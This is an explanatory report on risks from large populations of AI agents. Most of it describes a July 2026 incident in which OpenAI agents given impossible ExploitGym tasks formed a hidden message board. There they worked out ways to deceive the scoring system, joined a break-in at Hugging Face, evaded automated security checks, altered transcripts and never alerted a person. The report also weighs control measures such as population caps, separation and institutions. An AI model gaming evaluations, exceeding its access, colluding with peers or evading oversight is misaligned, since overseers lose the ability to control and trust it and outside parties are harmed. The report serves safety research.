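*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of group size using simulated agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. To study large groups, the researchers recorded how often each model chose each word in every possible situation, then simulated agents from those records. Groups could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. In one reversal, Llama groups of six or more settled on the word that a single copy was less likely to choose. Small groups could settle on either word, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same one. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

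For a choice this simple, a simulation of 10,000 agents may therefore be a good guide to how a million would behave. But a developer who tests only a dozen instances could see a mixture of outcomes, while the full population would reliably produce one of them. Research is much harder to extrapolate because instances do different jobs, use tools and change files that others depend on.

There is less evidence on responsibility. In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents scored between about 0.75 and 0.85 on ethics, compared with 0.95 for one agent. Most of the drop came with the second agent. With Opus 4.5, scores kept falling as teams grew to eight. Neither pattern is much evidence about how a million instances would behave, although each instance will see less of the whole if a developer divides the work more finely.

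Cheating of the kind DeepMind saw could become more common in larger populations. Only one agent has to find a trick if the rest can read about it, so a million agents have about the same chance of finding a trick as a hundred agents have of finding one that is 10,000 times easier. There would be proportionally more potential whistleblowers too, but they would have no more effect than DeepMind's did unless someone gave them the power to stop the cheating.

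## What did agents do when they began sharing memory unprompted?

Researchers set up all of those groups and gave their members ways to communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group on their own initiative, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They built a shared memory and used it to organize research projects that lasted days. About 700 of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face.

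OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not share their developers' aims.

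### How the group formed

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and had to attack one program through one specific flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't allow the attack. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

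Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some of them searched a software store that all the sandboxes shared, where they noticed traces of other agents. One agent realized that it could leave messages there and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Nobody had told these agents to contact each other, but Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) traces the habit back to well before the attack. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced the store after an outage, and agents had started two new boards by the end of July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.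 The case is therefore evidence about persistent agents with some training in cooperation, and other models might have ignored the store.

By July 13, the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 60 each. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, which had an official way to communicate, sent an average of 270 each in less time. About half of the posts that Wijk and colleagues could classify shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5 percent were explicit coordination, such as plans and claims on tasks.

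Most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the board. If it launched 20,000, for example, the group included 6 percent of them. Anderson pointed out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group was not a random sample of copies.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer took over and used the file to continue the project beyond what the founder's limited budget allowed.

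The successor became a coordinator. It wrote that the group could form a broad coalition but had "too many duplicate efforts", which can easily happen when copies share a goal. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

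This hierarchy was real but loose. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from around 20 percent on July 9 to 5 percent on July 11 as other agents took on the same role. The coordinator was not a main organizer of the Hugging Face attack, which had its own coordinators and specialized teams.

The agents also developed rules for sharing tools and files. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off on changing it, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could post the file. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and posted the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

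Other agents followed the rules only in form. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its work even though it had asked them to hold off.

Some conventions took several attempts to spread. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox because the main list of messages had become too long, but nobody wrote to the mailbox. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Its mailbox got replies, and other agents copied it. By July 13, after some cases of mistaken identity, 19 agents were using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

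The group corrected some of its mistakes the way a research community does. When sandboxes began to crash and restart, agents first blamed a memory shortage, then dropped that explanation as others reported counterexamples. One agent built an automatic log to distinguish between the remaining explanations. Others predicted the next wave of crashes from very little data, and at least one wrong forecast led agents to rush their plans.

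### Risks that agents took for the group

Before the attack, the group mostly researched ways to deceive the system that scored the test. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't learn how the system had scored that answer. The rest of the group could learn from the submission, but experimenting this way sometimes risked spoiling the agent's own result.

The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its own task was already lost, while the information it could provide "saves hundreds". The agent wrote that its instinct was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that going ahead was fairer. Another agent still had a very large budget when its peers urged it to volunteer. It concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

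Not every agent agreed. The one that first proposed these experiments backed out of its own. It estimated that the method would help in under 5 percent of cases and might ruin its task more than 20 percent of the time.

The volunteers resemble the members of Shulman's superorganisms, who sacrifice themselves for a common aim, but many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2 percent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 peers by one percentage point each. By volunteering, the agent gives up 0.02 expected passes and its peers gain one. It should volunteer even if it cares only a fiftieth as much about a peer's success as about its own. If its own chance were 50 percent, it would have to care at least half as much about a peer's success as about its own. The sacrifices therefore show some concern for other agents, or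 some deference to them, but not necessarily much.

Training may explain part of this. Anderson reported that OpenAI thought its agents deferred to others largely because it had trained them to work under an orchestrator. Wijk and colleagues also suggested that the agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions.

### Why so many joined the attack

The attack began as a minor part of the group's online research. Some agents tried to get private data on Hugging Face that might reveal how the scoring worked. On July 11, one gained access to files there and shared the method. Participation among agents on the board soon rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

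Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the test | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
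| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A chance to get their target program restarted | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, three-quarters of the agents joined without being ordered to, and hoping to pass the test was a much more common reason than wanting to help others. Having a place to pool information and a goal, set by their context, that many instances happened to share was enough to bring them together.

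The agents knew the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part. Another reasoned that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured, but here the majority's choice had real consequences.

Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought this wasn't their job, and others thought there was nobody to tell, although they had internet access by then. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, 24 of 100 agents raised the alarm. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepMind's group included every agent from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents mostly found the board by trying to cheat.

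Some agents treated the board as the authority. One considered emailing a researcher to ask politely for access to a private dataset, but it asked the group first. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent obeyed. The group's rules could restrain its members, but they stopped a fairly ordinary email while the break-in continued.

### How capable was the collective?

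Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The best evidence is the self-risking experiments, because a lone agent that stops running when it submits can't use what its submission reveals. The case is weaker for other milestones. The researchers acknowledged that, without further experiments, they could not tell how difficult these were or how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them. By July 13 the group had not achieved its main aim, a general way to pass the test.

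The agents had also spent days on a problem that did not exist. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They didn't rely on these answers because a paper about ExploitGym had convinced them that the scoring system would also check how the answers were obtained. OpenAI's version had no such check. A thousand extra agents did not correct the mistake, as one would expect when copies draw the same conclusion from the same source.

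The group was only partly resilient. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, including the 11 that an AI model had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. But the group's messages survived, and according to Cotra's summary of OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found them on July 19 and completed a project that the first group had left unfinished. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but were so conspicuous in the process that OpenAI quickly shut them down.

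The agents shared memory, specialized and made plans that lasted for days, all of which a strong optimizer would need to do. But their goal was only to pass an evaluation, and the setting made misbehaviour unusually likely. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, and Wijk and colleagues thought these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had also intentionally disabled monitoring systems, according to Anderson.

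The agents probably broke rules more because they were given impossible tasks than because the test involved cybersecurity. Cotra said that the investigators found no particular evidence that working on cybersecurity made the agents more willing to break rules. She mentioned a biology task in which OpenAI had failed to provide a working tool, and the agent also broke out of its sandbox and cheated. OpenAI's technical report lists as a lesson that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

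### Limits of the investigation

Three people spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The reviewers warned that its summaries might overstate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

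The investigators' understanding changed as they got more data. On their second visit, the available transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the messages about the attack. Cotra said they couldn't tell at that stage whether the holds and vetoes worked or were "some sort of weird play-acting". On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them. Agents had altered entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

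OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigation did not cover the agents' training or the later break-in at OpenAI. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, so they could not test whether a single copy would have behaved better without the board, or whether the group would have formed if every task had been possible.

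### A warning shot

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control over AI. A year earlier, she said, a typical cheating agent might spend minutes editing the tests its code had to pass. In the most ambitious case METR had described since then, one agent tried for a few hours to break into METR's systems. The July agents worked together for days, on some projects that might have taken weeks. They also gathered resources such as better internet access without a specific use in mind, in case they helped the group later. This behaviour fits the classic worry about advanced AI, although the final goal was trivial.

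Cotra found some comfort in how little the agents thought about people. The agents often tried to evade automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human attention. One exception was an agent that wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

Cotra doubted this indifference would last. The same models can give relationship advice, so they know a lot about how people think. They had also based their plans on a paper that described an automated check. If the paper had described people reading the transcripts instead, she expected the agents would have put similar effort into fooling those people. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving similar agents different descriptions of how their work will be checked.

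Cotra worried more that a slightly more capable group would launch new instances that no person knew about. The July agents depended on fixed budgets and spent much effort finding volunteers whose budgets were nearly gone. A group that could start its own instances would escape that limit, and Cotra thought this would quite likely become possible within six months unless security improved dramatically. A group that also hid from people might never cause a public incident, so she thought later warnings could be less clear.

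The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, said the case had changed his mind about conspiracies among AI agents. He had assumed that a conspiracy would collapse as soon as any member reported it. But that protection depends on members judging independently, and copies with similar prompts are "like one guy, really". The July agents did disagree about sacrifices, vetoes and the email, but they all made the same choice about whether to tell a person, which was the most important question for safety.

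*Safety's Second Way*, a post from the AI safety community, argues that other commentators treated the incident, a failure of many agents, mainly as a warning about takeover by a single model, and neglected existing research on multi-agent risks. It also criticizes OpenAI for not monitoring these risks after seeing them in its own systems. The complaint applies only partly to Cotra's forecasts, because she fears groups that would grow by recruiting new models.

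### Do such groups become more ambitious?

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued that groups like this one will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. His three-part argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk that swarms of agents could lead to an AI takeover.

Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to form groups because they need more resources, so they more often get stuck alone and look for help. For example, if 100 of 10,000 agents have ambitious goals and 90 percent of those get stuck, compared with 5 percent of the 9,900 with modest goals, then 90 ambitious agents and 495 modest ones look for help. Ambitious agents are 1 percent of the population but 15 percent of those looking for help. If greater capability reduces the modest agents' failure rate to 0.5 percent while the ambitious ones still get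 stuck as often, that 15 percent rises to about 65 percent.

The July agents sought each other out after getting stuck, as Anderson noted. But they were stuck mainly because their tasks were broken. If 35 percent of the modest agents in the example had impossible tasks, ambitious agents would make up only about 2.5 percent of those looking for help. The incident therefore supports the idea that stuck agents band together, but not the idea that they have unusually ambitious goals.

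The second part is drift within a group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, the agents with the most ambitious goals have the most reason to win others over, so those goals may spread. Anderson called this more speculative and conceded that the July group stayed focused on its evaluation. The investigators' report, published the same day as his argument, supports that concession. The agents' goal hardly changed, but their methods escalated from asking for help to attacking another company, and such escalation can do great harm even when the goal stays the same.

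The third part is selection, meaning that if developers or accidents keep breaking up groups, the most persistent and best hidden will survive. OpenAI erased one message board without noticing what it was for, and agents soon built others. Accounts of the incident may also enter the training data of future models and make such groups more likely, though Anderson did not expect a large effect. The weak step is inferring ambition from persistence, because a group could be very persistent about something as small as a test score.

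Anderson's argument would be stronger if groups also formed among agents with different training. He cited one other case, which he considered less serious than the OpenAI incident, in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic probably also trains its agents to work under orchestrators, he wrote, and the behaviour is less worrying if it comes mostly from that training than if models learn to band together because it helps them succeed at almost anything.

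## Can a large population be kept bounded as a whole?

A developer that can't rely on limits on each instance could try to limit the population instead. It could cap the number of instances, stop them from sharing what they learn, narrow what each one can do, divide authority among them, or mix different models. Most of these measures would also make the population less useful.

### Capping the number of instances

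A cap works only if the developer knows where to set it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, studied the danger that a population might add members without permission, which depends directly on the population's size. They asked when such a population would die out and when it would keep growing.

Let N be the number of active members. In each interval of average length τ, the members make one joint attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN members on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because people shut them down. The population therefore changes at the rate

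τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

It grows if κp(N) is greater than μ and shrinks if it is smaller, so the threshold is p(N) = μ/κ.

If each member worked alone with its own chance of success, q, the expected additions would be κqN and the losses μN. Both are proportional to N, so size would make no difference to whether the population grew. Collaboration changes this because a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka treated the joint attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, which gives

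p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ members, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time, the threshold is 20 percent and β is 0.035. The critical size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The table shows what happens at other sizes if κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, which give the same threshold.

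| Members | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −5.0% |
| 64 | 14% | −2.9% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 28% | +4.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | +9.4% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might conclude that the model was safe at any size. Testing 32 agents as well would barely help, because their success rate would be 12.2 percent, and distinguishing that reliably from 10 percent takes about 3,300 trials at each size by the usual statistical standards.

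Crawley and Tanaka therefore proposed *population pacing*. A developer would gradually increase the population in a controlled environment, measure how the population's abilities grow, estimate the critical size and keep deployments below that size. The developer would have to repeat this for each new model. If the 16 agents in the example succeeded 15 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90.

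The model makes the strong assumptions that nothing the population needs becomes scarce, so κ stays constant, and that the fraction of members lost also stays constant, although a larger population is probably easier to notice. If μ doubled to 0.2 in the example, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 1.7 million. In this model, finding and stopping unauthorized members quickly can therefore do far more than a modest cap on numbers. The model also assumes that each success adds members in proportion to the population. If each success added a fixed number instead, losses would eventually overtake additions and growth would stop.

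Other assumptions about teamwork also change the result. If a bottleneck limits how much work the group can combine, the critical size in the example rises to about 550. With a slightly lower β, every population shrinks, so there is no critical size. If members of large groups hinder one another, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

Very few data are available for the model. Crawley and Tanaka found published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, which gave values of β from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much the agents reasoned. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical size could be from about 90 to 1,800. They called their model a toy theory and said it does not show whether any current population is near a threshold. Their case for testing larger groups does not depend on the exact figures, since OpenAI has already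 run about 10,000 agents at once.

Capping a population may reduce its capability less than the cut in numbers suggests. In *Agensh* (2026), agents with a shared workspace had six hours to complete difficult programming tasks. Going from 1 agent to 128 raised the average share of tests passed from 19 to 29 percent, or about 1.4 percentage points per doubling. On one task, 1,024 agents reached 55 percent, compared with 34 percent for a single agent. If returns diminish this quickly, halving a population does little to reduce either its research output or its ability to cause harm.

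A developer can also keep to a cap on the number of instances without reducing the population's power. It could run a tenth as many instances at ten times the speed, which makes the collective more capable under the research production function. It could also give each instance its own team of helpers, since Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its internal helpers as one member if they act as one system. A limit on total computing power would be harder to get around, but it would also restrict work that poses no such danger.

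### Keeping instances apart

Separating the instances would turn a collective back into a population of instances working independently. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, measured the loss in performance this would cause. They gave identical agents the same task and a shared directory, then compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of independent agents.

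On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had a success rate of 8.0 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. A team of three matched 13 independent agents.

Results from one game suggest that separating agents can make some problems nearly impossible for them to solve. Single agents failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time. Those 64 failures are consistent with a single-agent success rate of up to about 4.6 percent, but even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21 percent of the time. However, the teams' advantage came from a few games, and they solved only four of the 25 games.

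Park and colleagues also had agents write programs to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In the best run, one agent suggested favouring positions where a piece touches many others. Its program was slow and barely improved the score, so the idea would have looked like a failure if the agents had been working apart. But a second agent read the description, rebuilt the method and made it fast enough to work, and a third extended it to count contact with the rectangle's sides. The team scored 0.945, against 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and 0.894 for the previous record.

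Separating agents didn't reduce performance in some other conditions. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, independent agents did better until each had written about 400,000 tokens, because the teams put effort into coordination before it improved their results. On a set of computer tasks where agents couldn't easily tell which partial solution was better, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra also solve the ARC-AGI-3 games easily, so the performance lost to separation on any particular task probably shrinks as models improve.

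Communication can make a search worse. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) found that agents with more reasoning ability crowded onto the paths that looked most informative. The average number of different possibilities they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on one task and from 14.2 to 8.8 on a physics task, which reduced the benefit of sharing results. But some work requires communication. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) included tasks where teammates had to act at the same moment or in quick succession. Removing communication hurt coordination more than removing the agents' reasoning or private notes.

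Even when separating instances is worthwhile, they may not stay apart, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer et al., 2026) tested how readily other models would communicate. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing a limited number of inputs. The prompt mentioned a message board but did not mention other agents or cooperation.

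Models from all five companies in the study posted messages, though some models posted none. When all five copies had the same eight functions, OpenAI's weakest model posted nothing and its strongest posted about 35 messages per run. Google's Argon 4 gained the most from the message board. Its average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their tests until it had worked out which inputs mattered, and they waited. In a further test, all four models that communicated posted more, on average, when the copies had functions in common.

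Eichhorn and colleagues then removed the board and left a note in a shared folder, supposedly from another agent, asking for data. The prompt mentioned neither the folder nor the note. Copies of the two strongest OpenAI models tested wrote messages in every run that allowed them few tests. Others ignored the request, and some Claude Fable 5.1 agents considered it irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. No agents tried to communicate when the folder was empty. Agents may therefore be much more willing to join an exchange than to start one, although in a large population only one agent has to start an exchange for others to join.

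Agents can coordinate without knowing that they are communicating. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and told each that it had its own scratch space. They actually shared one store, and two of them each held half of the same calculation. The agents succeeded jointly only through that store. Abrahamsson recommended that developers treat any shared storage as a communication channel, give each agent a separate section and keep a log.

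Complete separation is also hard to maintain in a research project, because someone eventually has to combine the results. A developer could have people review findings and release them at intervals, but this would slow work that depends on quick exchanges. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, three agents adopted a fourth agent's design within ten minutes. At that speed, 20 such exchanges in a row would take a little over three hours. If people released findings once a day, the same exchanges would take up to 20 days.

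### Narrowing what each instance can do

In making the case for bounded multi-agent systems, Hyland and colleagues argued that specialist agents could complete a task together without any one of them having a dangerous combination of abilities. For example, one agent might propose an action, another approve it and a third carry it out.

Narrow agents are also easier to check, because an inspector can compare an agent's behaviour with a short list of permitted inputs, tools and results. If something goes wrong, records of what passed between agents can help locate the fault.

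Hyland and colleagues acknowledged that specialization yields less general capability for the same computing power, and that open-ended research may be difficult to divide among specialists. One possible compromise is for a general agent to find a new method and for narrow agents to apply it repeatedly. This would suit routine laboratory analysis well, but the most ambitious research consists largely of finding new methods, which would still require the general agent.

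The main objection is that a population can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. Hyland and colleagues recognized this. They said a good framework should provide guarantees about how agents combine "where possible", and noted that several limited abilities might together be enough for harm.

Shen and colleagues found that dividing up work can weaken a safeguard. In their simulated consultancy, agents responsible for a whole proposal raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. In the news task, single agents mostly built systems that combined a language model with fixed rules, such as filtering out unverified sources, while teams mostly built systems without such rules. Although a narrow job can prevent an agent from doing harm on its own, the agent may not notice the harm it contributes to.

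Changing the organization's structure did little to help. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and lines of communication. The gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on any of these. The results only partly test Hyland and colleagues' proposal, because Shen and colleagues gave narrow instructions to general models, whereas Hyland and colleagues want agents that lack the dangerous abilities.

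In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) took the objection further. He argued that if developers have to align a group separately from its members, the members' alignment has not carried over to the group. The same problem returns when the group deals with people, companies and other groups, so someone has to establish good behaviour again at every level. Großmann conceded that none of the experiments he cited had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned.

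Moving the problem from individual instances to whole projects could still be progress. A developer might have a million instances but only a few large projects, and it could test and monitor each project as a unit. But a realistic test of a project may need nearly as many instances as the project itself, and running that many instances for testing is also the main expense of population pacing.

### Giving the population institutions

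Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argued that AI populations need their own equivalents of the courts, markets and bureaucracies that let human societies function without every citizen being good. They compared today's usual training method, in which people correct a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and thought it could not scale to billions of agents. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror have clear rules, whoever fills them. AI systems with different values, such as fairness and openness, could similarly check one another, with people holding some of the roles.

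Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, turned this general idea into seven principles and applied them to research:

- Agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it.
- Those with authority should have to justify their decisions, and others should be able to appeal.
- Different agents should do jobs that call for different standards.
- The population should pursue competing approaches and keep some judgments independent.
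- Agents should receive credit for finding and correcting errors.
- People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, while agents choose their methods.
- People should revise the rules when they have unintended effects.

Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that uses several of these principles. Agents' operators earn credits for good reviews and spend them to submit papers. Törnberg also suggested that reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and that they record their opinions before seeing anyone else's.

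Such checks use part of the population's capacity. If every piece of work needs two reviews, and each takes a quarter as much effort as the work itself, a third of all effort goes to reviewing. That may be worthwhile if it prevents other agents from building on mistakes. But agents could trade favourable reviews or write superficial ones to earn credits, as Törnberg acknowledged.

A deeper objection is that an institution can make a population more effective without giving it a better purpose. Törnberg distinguished *collective capability* (what a population can achieve) from *collective alignment* (whether it keeps to the goals and limits people set). The July agents had file owners, vetoes and a division of labour, all of which helped them pursue an unauthorized project.

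Institutions could help most where agents already notice a problem but can't act on it. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, for example, independent checkers with the power to suspend the shared library might have acted on the whistleblowers' warnings. Suspending it would have prevented little useful research, since the group had solved the remaining problems only by cheating.

So far, these proposals rest mostly on experience with people. Törnberg called for experiments in which identical populations work under different rules and researchers measure capability and alignment separately. Such experiments are much easier with AI than with human societies, because a researcher can start each population from the same state.

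### Mixing different models

If copies of one model fill every role in an institution, the author, reviewer and appeals judge may all make the same mistake. Mixing models reduces this risk. Suppose each of two models misses one serious error in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in 10,000 gets past both. But if the second model also misses half of the errors the first misses, one in 200 gets past both. Models from different companies often learn from similar data, so mixing them could help much less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

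Mixing models also makes teamwork harder. Eichhorn and colleagues suggested that copies may find it easier to contact one another and agree on a format because they share training and habits. Each of their groups consisted of copies of a single model, so they could not tell whether a model that stays silent among its own copies would answer a different one. Mixing also lowers ability, since a mixed population has to include some models that are not the best available. In Kim and colleagues' web tasks, mixed teams with an orchestrator did worse than teams that used only the stronger model.

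A developer could reduce these drawbacks by using copies of one model for most of the research and different models to check it. The copies would still coordinate easily, and the checkers would be less likely to share their blind spots. This would do little to preserve variety in the research itself.

### When limits are expensive

These limits would remove most of the features that make a population useful for hard research. When nobody knows in advance how to divide a problem, instances need to read each other's partial results, change direction and hand over half-finished ideas. They also need broad abilities, because the next step might require a skill nobody planned for. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked this way, sending millions of messages and building on an earlier result about a simpler equation. The same flexibility would help a population continue a project that its developer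 wanted to stop.

The conflict is much weaker when work splits into independent parts. For most of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results in October 2026, a single agent worked on a single problem. Instances doing such work lose little by running in separate sandboxes with no shared storage. The same is true of other jobs with many separate parts, such as searching code for bugs. In these cases, the developer can run a very large population without creating a collective.

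Developers can log shared storage, let a checker halt a project and quickly shut down unauthorized instances while leaving the main lines of communication open. These safeguards hinder the work little, even when it can't be divided among separate instances, but they are weaker than separation because they depend on someone recognizing a problem in time. A developer could keep instances apart by default and allow open communication only on projects that need it, with a smaller population and closer monitoring. Commercial pressure will work against this, because the projects that gain most from open communication are often the ones developers most want to expand.
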